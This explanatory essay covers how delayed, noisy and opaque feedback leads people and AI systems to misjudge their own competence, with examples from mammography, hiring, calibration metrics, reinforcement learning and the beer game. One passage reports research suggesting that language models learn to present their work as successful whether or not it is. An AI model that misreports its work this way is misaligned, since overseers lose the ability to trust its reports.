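# How learners misjudge their own competence when outcomes arrive late and are hard to read

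## Slow, noisy and opaque feedback, and how self-assessment is measured

Self-assessment is a learner's estimate of its own ability, or of its chance of succeeding at a task. People make such estimates about their driving, investments and diagnoses, and AI systems increasingly have to make them about the work they take on. Much of the evidence for these estimates comes from outcome feedback, which is information about how an action or judgment turned out, rather than comments on how the learner went about it. This feedback often arrives late and often gives little indication of what caused the result.

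Radiologists who screen for breast cancer work under these conditions. Timmers, van Doorne-Nagtegaal and colleagues (2012), in *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)*, studied 93,793 women screened around Amsterdam in 2005 and 2006, in a programme where each radiologist reads over 12,000 mammograms a year. The radiologists referred 1,545 women to hospital, 485 of whom proved to have cancer within a year. They cleared the other 92,248, but doctors found cancer in 253 of those women within the next two years. Wang, Gottschal and colleagues (2020), in *Mammographic sensitivity as a function of tumor size*, use a median of 502 days between a screening and the diagnosis of such an "interval cancer". A radiologist therefore reads about 16,500 more mammograms between a typical miss and the news of it.

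The outcomes are hard to interpret even when they arrive. At the Amsterdam rate, 12,000 readings lead to about 32 interval cancers, and chance alone would move that count between roughly 21 and 44 for a radiologist whose skill never changed. Not every interval cancer reflects a mistake, because some tumours stay invisible on a mammogram even at more than 70 millimetres across, as Wang and colleagues point out. Conversely, a slow-growing tumour that the radiologist overlooked may be found at the next screening and counted as a detection.

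Shared reading and group audits also blur individual responsibility. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram and auditors review whole groups of readers about every three years. The programme's targets cover how many women the group recalls, how many cancers it detects and what share of recalls prove to be cancer. None of these directly counts missed cancers. Even regular reports may do little to help readers judge their own skill. *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a survey in which 96% of the radiologists received audit reports, but the researchers found minimal evidence that this made them better at estimating their own performance.

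### Delay, noise and opacity

Delay is the time, or the number of further decisions, between an action and learning its outcome. Noise is random error in outcomes or in their measurement, which averages out over enough cases. Opacity is any feature of feedback that hides what caused an outcome or which cases are missing, so that more cases do not remove the resulting error. The radiologists face all three at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm each does, and this is easier to see with a simpler learner.

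Take someone who makes one decision a week, succeeds about half the time, and hears each result 26 weeks later. After a year, 26 of the 52 results are in. The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate $p$ based on $n$ results is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the learner knows its rate to about plus or minus 19 points. With instant results it would have all 52, and a margin of 14. Delay has cost five points of precision, and the cost fades: after ten years the margins are 4.4 and 4.3. (This assumes that the learner's ability has stood still. If it is improving, late results describe somebody it no longer is.)

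Now suppose that a random 30% of results also reach the learner reversed, with successes reported as failures and failures as successes. The rate it sees is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3 + 0.4p$, so a ten-point change in its true success rate moves the reported rate by only four points. If the learner knows about the 30%, it can correct the reported rate by subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.4. Epidemiologists apply the same correction to imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the margin of error is also divided by 0.4, which here widens it from 19 points to 48. A success rate of "50%, give or take 48" is close to no information. More results still narrow the margin, but getting it back to 19 points takes 163 of them, or a little over three and a half years at one decision a week.

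Collecting more results won't reveal a learner's true success rate if the learner doesn't know how often the reports are wrong. Someone who succeeds 70% of the time, with 30% of reports wrong, will see a success rate that settles at 58%. A learner who succeeds 58% of the time and gets accurate reports would see the same rate, as would one who never fails but gets wrong reports 42% of the time. A million more results would measure the 58% more precisely, but the true rate could still be anywhere from 58% to 100%. The exception is a learner whose true rate is exactly 50%, who will see the correct rate as long as successes and failures are misreported equally often. Misreporting therefore makes feedback opaque when the learner doesn't know the error rate, but only noisy when they do.

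Edwards and colleagues give an example in which this kind of partial ignorance accounts for most of the uncertainty. In an East African survey, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's accuracy on uninfected people, which a validation study had estimated from only 32 such people. Testing more women in the survey would therefore have barely reduced the standard error.

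Missing results can do more harm than wrong ones. If dissatisfied clients never write back, the weekly learner hears from about 13 of its first 26 clients, all pleased. The record it sees is perfect and will still be perfect in ten years. A learner who knew that silence meant failure could count the silences, but when feedback is slow, silence may also mean that the reply hasn't arrived yet. Delay does little harm on its own in this example, but it makes missing results harder to notice.

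### What overconfidence means

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you are better than others, as when a student guesses that she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. For example, when people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, or for similar estimates, their ranges are so narrow that they contain the true answer less than half the time. From here on, "overconfidence" means overestimation unless another sense is named. It is the amount by which predicted success exceeds actual success.

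On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. For example, a student might expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, then finish it with an unbiased but noisy sense of the actual score. The sensible estimate lies between the two. If both deserve equal weight, students who scored 3 will on average estimate 4, and students who scored 9 will estimate 7. They know even less about other students' scores, so their estimates of those stay closer to 5. After a hard quiz, they therefore overestimate their own scores, but overestimate their classmates' scores even more.

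Noise is therefore enough to make a learner who reasons perfectly well overestimate their performance on hard tasks, so such overestimation does not by itself show that a motive is responsible. Overestimation can also occur without delayed feedback. According to the teaching page *Overconfidence*, professional golfers believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, but the true average is nearer 55%, even though they see the result of each putt within seconds.

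Language models show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence was 34%, while their true chance of being right was under 10%. On easy science questions, nearly all of the models were underconfident.

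Such figures are ambiguous because most studies ask how confident people are in single answers. Moore and Healy note that overestimation and overprecision can't be distinguished in that case. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is both too sure of a fact (overprecision) and too sure of their score on that question (overestimation). Most tests of AI models also measure confidence in single answers.

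### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

A learner can also be right about its average chance of success while knowing little about which tasks it will complete. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a well-calibrated learner completes 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is how well a learner's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, however high or low that confidence is on average. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo attempt the same ten tasks, each stating a chance of success before every task, and all three complete only the first six.

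| | Result | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–4 | completed | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Tasks 5–6 | completed | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Task 7 | failed | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks 8–10 | failed | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | | 0 | 26 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.24 | 0.262 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

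Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share completed, calculated within groups of predictions sorted by stated confidence and weighted by group size. Ben said 90% six times and completed all six, a gap of 10 points. He said 80% four times and completed none, a gap of 80. The weighted average is 38 points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately.

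The Brier score is the average of $(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Turned into a reward, $1-(c-Y)^2$, it has a useful property: a learner earns most, on average, by saying what it believes. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the learner says, and the first is zero only when $c=p$. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses this reward to train agents to state their chance of finishing a task. A plain penalty of $|c-Y|$ doesn't generally make $c=p$ the best answer. If $p$ is 0.6, claiming 100% gives the lowest expected penalty.

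AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Cleo ranks 12 correctly, ties 10 and gets 2 wrong, for an AUROC of 17/24. Only the order of the confidence ratings matters, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so Ben scores a perfect 1 despite his inflated ratings.

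Ann is perfectly calibrated. She knows that she completes six tasks in ten, but has no idea which six. Weather forecasters call such a prediction the climatological forecast, a term that *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses for stating the long-run frequency. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that this forecast always earns a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the success rate, so Ann scores 0.24. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, explains that the score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. That gives 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Ann, 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20 for Cleo, and 0.262 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.262 for Ben. Ben scores worse than Ann even though he separates the tasks perfectly.

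Even so, an overseer should probably prefer Ben. Anyone with his track record in hand can learn to read his 80% as a warning, which nobody can do with Ann's 60%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction: a user will misinterpret badly calibrated confidence, but confidence that does not discriminate carries no information. Optimizing only for calibration can even destroy information that the confidence carried. Resin re-examined a method that replaces a classifier's stated probabilities with the frequencies observed for similar ones. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, it cut the calibration error by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 78% to 48%.

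AUROC can overstate how well an agent judges its own work on tasks with many steps. The agent may score well because some tasks are plainly easier, or because the attempt is nearly over. Hathidara found that a predictor given only the number of steps taken and the length of the output, without the agent's stated confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

All these measures take the recorded outcomes as true. If failures go unreported, a learner who always says 100% gets a perfect Brier score.

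### Value estimates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards it receives after acting. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value of a situation as the total reward the program can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the difference between reward and value as one between immediate and long-run performance.

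When a program is rewarded only at the end, it must work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the difficulty to delay. Opacity also causes much of it, because a final reward would not show which decisions deserved credit even if it arrived instantly. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out to address this. The problem is most acute for long-horizon agents, AI systems that take many dependent steps before anyone can judge the result. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck in training language models to reason and to act.

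A value estimate can be a self-assessment. If the reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing, the value of a situation is the probability that the program, behaving as it now does, will succeed from there. The estimate can be too high or too low, and all the measures above apply to it. But a value of 0.9 may reflect a capable program or an easy task, and the value alone doesn't distinguish the two. The estimate also predicts reward, so if a faulty test rewards broken work, an accurate estimate will be high for broken work. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) accordingly treats the expected outcome as only one of several things an autonomous system should check when judging its own competence. Some methods for training language models use no value estimate, so the only self-assessment available may be the one the model outputs when asked.

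### Five explanations

Researchers in five fields, working mostly apart, have given accounts of how slow, noisy and opaque feedback distorts self-assessment and the choice of strategy. Judgment researchers argue that experience gives people a biased sample in "wicked" environments, where, unlike in "kind" ones, the cases they learn from differ systematically from the cases they must judge. Students of dynamic systems hold that delay hides which strategy works, because the effects of one decision arrive mixed up with those of later ones. Economists have modelled learners who explain outcomes in their own favour and so draw the wrong lesson even from plentiful evidence. Reinforcement-learning theorists take a more optimistic view, in which delay only slows learning and adds a limited amount to regret, the reward lost by not making the best choice from the start. Work on language models suggests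 that training rewards looking successful, so a model learns to present its work as good whether or not it is.

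## The view that experience gives a biased sample

Many professionals who predict poorly stay confident through years of practice. One explanation from judgment researchers is that people draw reasonable conclusions from the cases they see, but those cases are unrepresentative.

### Why confidence survives poor judgment

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, studied judgments used to choose between actions, such as whom to hire or admit. An employer later learns how the applicants they hired turned out, but usually learns nothing about how the ones they rejected would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, list three features of such tasks that can produce good results without good judgment: the base rate (the share of all cases that would turn out well anyway), the selection ratio (the share that the judge accepts), and treatment effects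 (any changes that acceptance itself makes to the outcome).

Suppose a manager hires 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 60% of all the applicants would succeed in the job without help. She chooses no better than chance, so the people she hires are no more likely to succeed without help than those she turns away.

| | Would succeed unaided | Would fail unaided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 120 | 80 | 200 |
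| Turned away | 480 | 320 | 800 |

The firm mentors everyone it hires, which saves 40 of the 80 who would otherwise have failed. The manager therefore sees 160 of her 200 hires succeed, a hit rate of 80%. Judged by how applicants would have done without mentoring, she was right to hire 120 people and turn away 320, so only 44% of her 1,000 decisions were correct. Choosing at random would do equally well on average. Even a perfect manager would reach only 60%, because 600 good applicants were competing for 200 places. Of the 80 percentage points in her hit rate, 60 come from the quality of the applicants and 20 from the mentoring.

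She won't learn this from more experience, even though after ten such years she will have 2,000 results and will know her hit rate to within two points. Because her problem is opacity, hearing the results sooner or measuring them more accurately wouldn't help either.

If she predicts that 80% of next year's hires will succeed, she will be right, so it would be slightly wrong to call her overconfident about them. Her mistake is to credit her own judgment for their success, which will lead her to overestimate how many hires will succeed once she moves to a firm that has no mentoring or attracts weaker applicants.

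A second manager also hires 200 of 1,000 applicants, but only 30% of her applicants would succeed and nobody gets a mentor. Half of her hires succeed. Of the 800 people she turned away, 200 would have succeeded, or 25%, so her hires succeed at twice the rate of those she rejected. Seventy per cent of her decisions were right. An employer who compared the success rates of the two managers' hires, 80% and 50%, would promote the wrong manager.

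When a manager has some skill at judging applicants, the selection ratio (the share of applicants she hires) affects her success rate. Suppose her ratings correlate 0.3 with later performance, both follow a bell curve, and 60% of applicants would succeed. If she hires half of them, about 69% of her hires will succeed. If she hires one in ten, about 79% will. Hiring a smaller share improves her record without improving her judgment, and leaves her with fewer results to learn from.

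Einhorn and Hogarth combined these factors in a formal model and found a wide range of conditions in which people would learn to be, and remain, overconfident in poor judgment. The model shows that such feedback could have this effect, but not how often it does in real firms. They also suggest that memory would make the problem worse. Working out a success rate requires keeping track of what didn't happen as well as what did, but people tend to remember counts rather than rates. A manager can easily recall dozens of good hires without considering how many hires they made in total.

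Employers almost never find out how their rejected applicants would have done. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes an exception at the University of Texas Medical School at Houston. In 1979, the state legislature forced the school to admit 50 more students, whom it had already rejected largely because of impressions from interviews. Those students did about as well as the ones the school had originally chosen. The interviewers would never have learned this by observing only the students they had chosen.

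### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, generalise the problem. People learn in one setting (L) and apply what they learned in another, the target setting (T). How well that learning applies depends on how closely the cases in the two settings match. The framework has six cases, which the paper illustrates with hiring.

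| Case | How L and T compare | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | A test predicts performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | L lacks some of what is in T | The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed |
| D (wicked) | T lacks some of what is in L | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know |
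| E (wicked) | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people hired get special treatment that inflates their performance |
| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by looks, which have no bearing on performance |

The manager with the 80% hit rate faces both case C and case E. Hogarth and colleagues note that people may predict worse in a very noisy version of case B, which is a kind environment, than in some wicked ones. But the mismatch in case B is purely random, so their distinction between B and the cases below it is close to the distinction between noise and opacity. Delay has no case of its own, but it can lead to case D. If results take three years to arrive, the applicants may have changed by the time the manager learns how to pick them.

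Hogarth first used the term "wicked" in 2001, with the example of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for spotting typhoid fever before patients had clear symptoms. He believed that the tongue showed early signs of the disease, so he felt the tongues of patients on the ward and predicted which would fall ill. He was always right, because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. His feedback was accurate, and each new patient gave him more reason to trust his method. He could have found the error only by changing what he did, for instance by looking at the tongues without touching them.

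Missing cases can make people's estimates too high or too low, depending on which cases are missing. Investors overestimate the past returns of mutual funds because fund companies quietly close the ones that did badly. But a manager who sees when employees fall short of a task, and never sees how much more they could have done when they finish it, will tend to underestimate them.

If people process cases reasonably well, they should do better when the cases they learn from match the ones they have to judge. Hogarth and Soyer tested this in 2011 with probability problems that people usually get wrong. Participants watched a simulation produce one outcome after another, which gave them matching cases. They answered quite accurately and were confident in their answers. This is good evidence for the view, though a simulation can only supply cases that its designer already knows how to generate.

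### When bad results end the search

In the hiring example, the missing cases were people the manager had judged unfavourably from the start. Cases can also be missing because of a learner's earlier experiences. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

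In a hypothetical example, many learners try a new method that works half the time. Each tries it twice, gives it up for good if both attempts fail, and otherwise continues long enough to learn the true rate. After two attempts, a quarter of the learners have had no successes, half have had one and a quarter have had two, so their average estimate of the success rate is 50%, which is correct. Those who had two successes keep going and correct their overestimate, but those who had two failures have quit and never correct their underestimate. In the end, three quarters of the learners believe the rate is 50% and one quarter believe it is 0%, for an average of 37.5%.

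The early failures in this example happened by chance, and more attempts would have averaged them out. But the learners stopped trying, so they kept a mistaken view of their competence even though none of them had misread a result or reasoned oddly about it.

The effect also changes which strategies people choose. Suppose an older method delivers half the benefit every time, so the two methods are equally good on average. The older one never produces two failures in a row, so nobody abandons it. A quarter of the learners end up avoiding the riskier method, although none of them dislikes risk. Denrell and March argue that much of what looks like risk aversion or resistance to change, in people and in organisations, could come from repeating what has worked. Denrell has since used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and favouritism towards one's own group, since people who have a bad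 first encounter with someone tend to avoid a second.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the bias remains when learners choose an option less often after it disappoints them, rather than giving it up completely. The bias even affects most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

This suggests that people will underrate themselves at things they gave up early, such as public speaking after two bad talks. Delayed results may protect them from this error. If a learner uses a new method once a week and gets each result 26 weeks later, she will have about 25 more attempts under way when the first two failures come in. Even if she stops at once, the remaining results will still arrive and correct her judgment. The drawback is that she would also spend half a year on a method that was useless.

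### Noisy knowledge of one's own performance

Moore and Healy's explanation of overestimation, introduced above, shares the assumption that people reason tolerably well from poor information. It needs no missing cases, only noise. If a student expected a score of $m$ and comes away from the quiz with a noisy impression $y$, her best estimate of her true score $X$ is

$$E[X \mid y] = w\,m + (1-w)\,y, \qquad w = \frac{v_E}{v_X + v_E},$$

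where $v_E$ is the variance of the error in her impression and $v_X$ is the variance of the scores she thought possible. The vaguer her impression, the more weight she should give to what she expected beforehand. (The paper prints a larger numerator for $w$, but that would give her expectation some weight even when her impression was exact, which Moore and Healy themselves rule out.)

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and earned money for predicting scores accurately. Before a quiz, they expected to score 5.36 on average. This is how they did, and how they thought they had done before seeing the answers:

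| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

With these averages, the formula gives prior expectations a weight of about 17% for the hard quizzes and 6% for the easy ones. The lower weight for easy quizzes makes sense if people have a clearer idea of how they did on easy questions. Most people know whether they can name the capital of the United States, but they may not know whether their guess on a hard question was right.

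Across all the quizzes, participants overestimated their scores by only about 0.2 points. A researcher who had set only the hard quizzes would have concluded that they were overconfident, and one who had set only the easy quizzes would have concluded that they were underconfident. In either case the researcher, rather than the participants, would have drawn a biased sample. Moore and Healy observe that studies reporting overestimation have tended to use difficult tasks.

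Participants graded their own answers and saw their score after every quiz, so their feedback was prompt and clear. Moore and Healy found no steady improvement over the 18 rounds. Overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first three rounds to 0.63 in the last three, but most of the fall came early. They argue that there was little to learn, because knowing your last score doesn't make your impression of the next quiz more precise.

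The same logic also leads people to rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones, which affects their decisions about where to compete. *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues had people decide whether to enter a market. Too many entered when the industry looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked hard.

Noise cannot explain everything in the quiz data. Participants also estimated how likely each possible score was, for themselves and for another person. Moore and Healy used these estimates to build ranges that participants were, on average, 90.5% confident contained the true score, but only 73.1% of the ranges did. People who know their information is poor should give wider ranges, so this is a fault in how people handle information, and Moore and Healy say their theory explains little of it. They don't claim that people reason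 perfectly. Their account of overestimation requires only that people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they saw.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorsed this view, although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had spent his studying how firefighters and other experts make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuitions if two conditions hold. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are stably related to what happens next. People must also have enough chance to learn these cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

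Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, although researchers had to question them closely to find out which signs they used. Stock picking lacks valid cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Cues can be valid without being certain, so poker players can learn which bets are good even though they often lose those bets.

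Kahneman and Klein write that human learning "is normally quite efficient" and that, except in wicked environments, people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough rapid feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

The conditions can hold for one part of a job and fail for another. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman suspects that this explains much professional overconfidence. Financial analysts and psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, and some of it is deservedly encouraging. They carry the resulting confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

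The hiring manager would meet Kahneman and Klein's demand for rapid feedback and still learn the wrong thing. We also can't tell from their list of conditions how much harm delay does by itself, because in the professions they compare, slow feedback tends to be ambiguous too, and the outcomes are often hard to predict in any case.

People also don't use valid cues as well as they might. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using personality-test results. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they were based on. They used only knowledge the clinicians already had, but applied it the same way every time.

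### Whether people could correct for missing cases

The manager knows she has turned away 800 people, so it seems she could allow for never having seen how they would have done.

She could try to correct for the outcomes she never sees, but she would learn little about her accuracy. Suppose she counts all 160 successes among her hires as correct decisions. If every rejected applicant would have failed, she was right 96% of the time. If every one of them would have succeeded, she was right 16% of the time. Her records are consistent with any figure in between. Hogarth and colleagues make the general point that, even in theory, it is unclear how someone should correct for observations they don't have.

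She needs different data. She could fill 100 places with her favourites and 100 by lottery from the remaining applicants, then mentor everybody. The mentoring would help both groups, so it would no longer make her judgment look better than it is. If her judgment is worthless, both groups will succeed about 80% of the time, and the margin of error on the difference will be about 11 percentage points. One year's hiring would therefore be enough to show a manager that she was wrong to believe she had a large advantage.

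But people with good judgment lose the most by running experiments like this. If her favourites would succeed 90% of the time and lottery winners 70%, she gives up 20 successful hires for every 100 people she hires by lottery. Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same dilemma for a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The service itself brings in better tips and so confirms his predictions. To test them, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and he might lose income. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood the dilemma would always choose to find out whether their judgment is good.

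Many people don't notice that their feedback is poor. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) reports four experiments in which people could not tell when information about outcomes was useful and when it was useless. Someone who can't tell the difference has no reason to discount misleading feedback or seek better feedback.

People also overlook obvious selection. *Overconfidence* describes a 1999 experiment in which Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players choose whether to enter a market. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and each entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10. For some sessions, the organisers had asked for volunteers for an experiment that would reward knowledge of sports or current events. More players entered the market in those sessions, and in most rounds the entrants lost money overall. They seem to have forgotten that their rivals had answered the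 same invitation.

Hogarth and colleagues suggest several reasons why people treat the cases they have seen as if they matched the ones they must judge. Doing so takes little effort and is often good enough, because many decisions require only a rough sense of which option is better. To correct for a mismatch, people would have to reflect on how they got their information, which they may be unable to do. Einhorn and Hogarth add that people seldom look for evidence against what they believe, and that most attempts to change this have failed.

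This weakens the claim that people process what they see fairly well. The manager can't be blamed for not knowing how her rejected applicants would have done. But a good reasoner who knew that her own accuracy could be anywhere from 16% to 96% would be very unsure of her judgment. People in the manager's position generally aren't, so their error comes partly from their own reasoning as well as from their environment.

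Confidence can also arise without a biased sample of past successes, or any record of outcomes at all. Dana and colleagues had students predict other students' grades, sometimes after an interview in which the other student secretly chose answers by a random rule. The interviewers made sense of the random answers and were as confident in their impressions as after a real interview. Interviews made their predictions worse, but people still preferred a random interview to none when asked to choose.

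Kahneman's own experience is even harder to explain on this view. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. The training school then sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even with this evidence, which the hiring manager lacks, he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

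## The view that delay hides which strategy works

Delay did little harm to the weekly learner described earlier, because each late result was labelled with the decision that produced it. A factory manager, by contrast, sees only a single figure for this month's output, which depends on last week's overtime, last quarter's maintenance and last year's training. Researchers in system dynamics, a field that simulates how systems respond over time to the decisions of people inside them, argue that people in this position forget what they have already set in motion and credit or blame whatever they did most recently. If that is right, delay can itself make outcomes hard to read, and a manager may grow increasingly certain of a strategy that does harm.

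### The beer distribution game

The best-known evidence comes from a board game developed at MIT to teach management students. Sterman turned it into an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Four players run a supply chain for beer, as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders, then decides how much to order from the next player up the chain (the factory decides how much to brew). Orders and shipments take time, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Keeping a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

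The public buys four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards. The players turned this one increase into a boom and a bust. Stocks ran out along the chain, everyone ordered more, and factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The shortage was worst between weeks 20 and 25, when the average player owed 35 cases. About five weeks later, after the beer had arrived, the average player had 40 cases in stock and had almost stopped ordering.

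Teams ran up average costs of $2,028 in the 11 games with reliable records. For comparison, Sterman searched for the best settings of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. Four simulated players following it would have run up $204. The rule is

$$\text{order} = \max\{0,\ \hat{L} + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta\,SL)\}.$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the demand the player expects, $S$ is the stock in hand minus any backlog, and $SL$ is the supply line, the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. $S'$ is a target level. The player tries to make up a share $\alpha$ of any shortfall each week, and takes a share $\beta$ of the supply line into account. The best setting for both shares is 1.

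Sterman also fitted the rule to each of the 44 players, and on average it explained 71% of the variation in their orders. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, so players ordered as if about two thirds of the beer on its way to them did not exist. Only five players took more than two thirds of it into account.

Suppose a player is 30 cases short, beer takes three weeks to arrive, and she tries to make up 65% of any shortfall each week. If she ignores her supply line, she orders 19.5 extra cases in each of the three weeks, or 58.5 in all, nearly twice what she needs. Counting the supply line would change her extra orders to 19.5, 6.8 and 2.4, just under 30 in all. Sterman compares a player who ignores the supply line to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first one reaches the table. One factory player did ignore it, with an $\alpha$ of 0.65 and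 a $\beta$ of zero. That player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory player, who counted the whole supply line, received more erratic orders from the distributor and smoothed them out.

Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what the public had bought. Most drew a curve that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell sharply, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many said they would have done better with a better forecast of demand, but even a perfect forecast won't stop someone who ignores the supply line from over-ordering. These players knew their results were bad, but they misjudged the cause and so would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

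The orders that the factory players received had soared and then collapsed, and the players could not see that the public's purchases had done neither. Part of their mistake therefore came from hidden information, and delay alone would not have caused that part.

The game also differs from Goldberg's study of clinicians, in which formulas modeled on the clinicians' judgments beat them by applying their knowledge more consistently. When Sterman replaced the players with rules that described their decisions, costs fell by only about 5%, because the players were already following a bad rule fairly consistently.

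### Strategies that pay late

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned what works but are wrong about how their actions and outcomes are linked. Late results make this mistake easy to make. Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, give the example of football fans, who judge a manager by the team's current results even though earlier managers' decisions still affect those results.

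Levitt and March also describe the competency trap, in which an organisation gets decent results from an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and never gets good enough at a better one to benefit from it. A typist who manages 40 words a minute with two fingers may drop to 15 on her first day of touch-typing. She can measure both speeds accurately and immediately, but she learns very little about touch-typing as a method from her first-day speed. Unlike the hot stove effect, the competency trap doesn't require early bad luck, because nearly every beginner is slow.

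Repenning and Sterman (2002) found a more damaging version, the capability trap, in a manufacturing company. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describe the choice its managers faced when they missed a production target. They could spend time on maintenance and better processes, which would raise output later, or press people to work harder and skip maintenance, which would raise output immediately but lower it later.

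Two hypothetical factories each spend a tenth of their hours on maintenance and improvement, just enough to keep productivity steady, and make 90 units a month. The manager of the first moves all hours to production. The manager of the second raises the share spent on maintenance and improvement to a fifth. Productivity stays the same in both factories for three months. From the fourth month, it falls by 2% of its original level each month in the first factory and rises by the same amount in the second.

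| Month | All hours on production | A fifth on improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100 | 80 |
| 6 | 94 | 85 |
| 8 | 90 | 88 |
| 9 | 88 | 90 |
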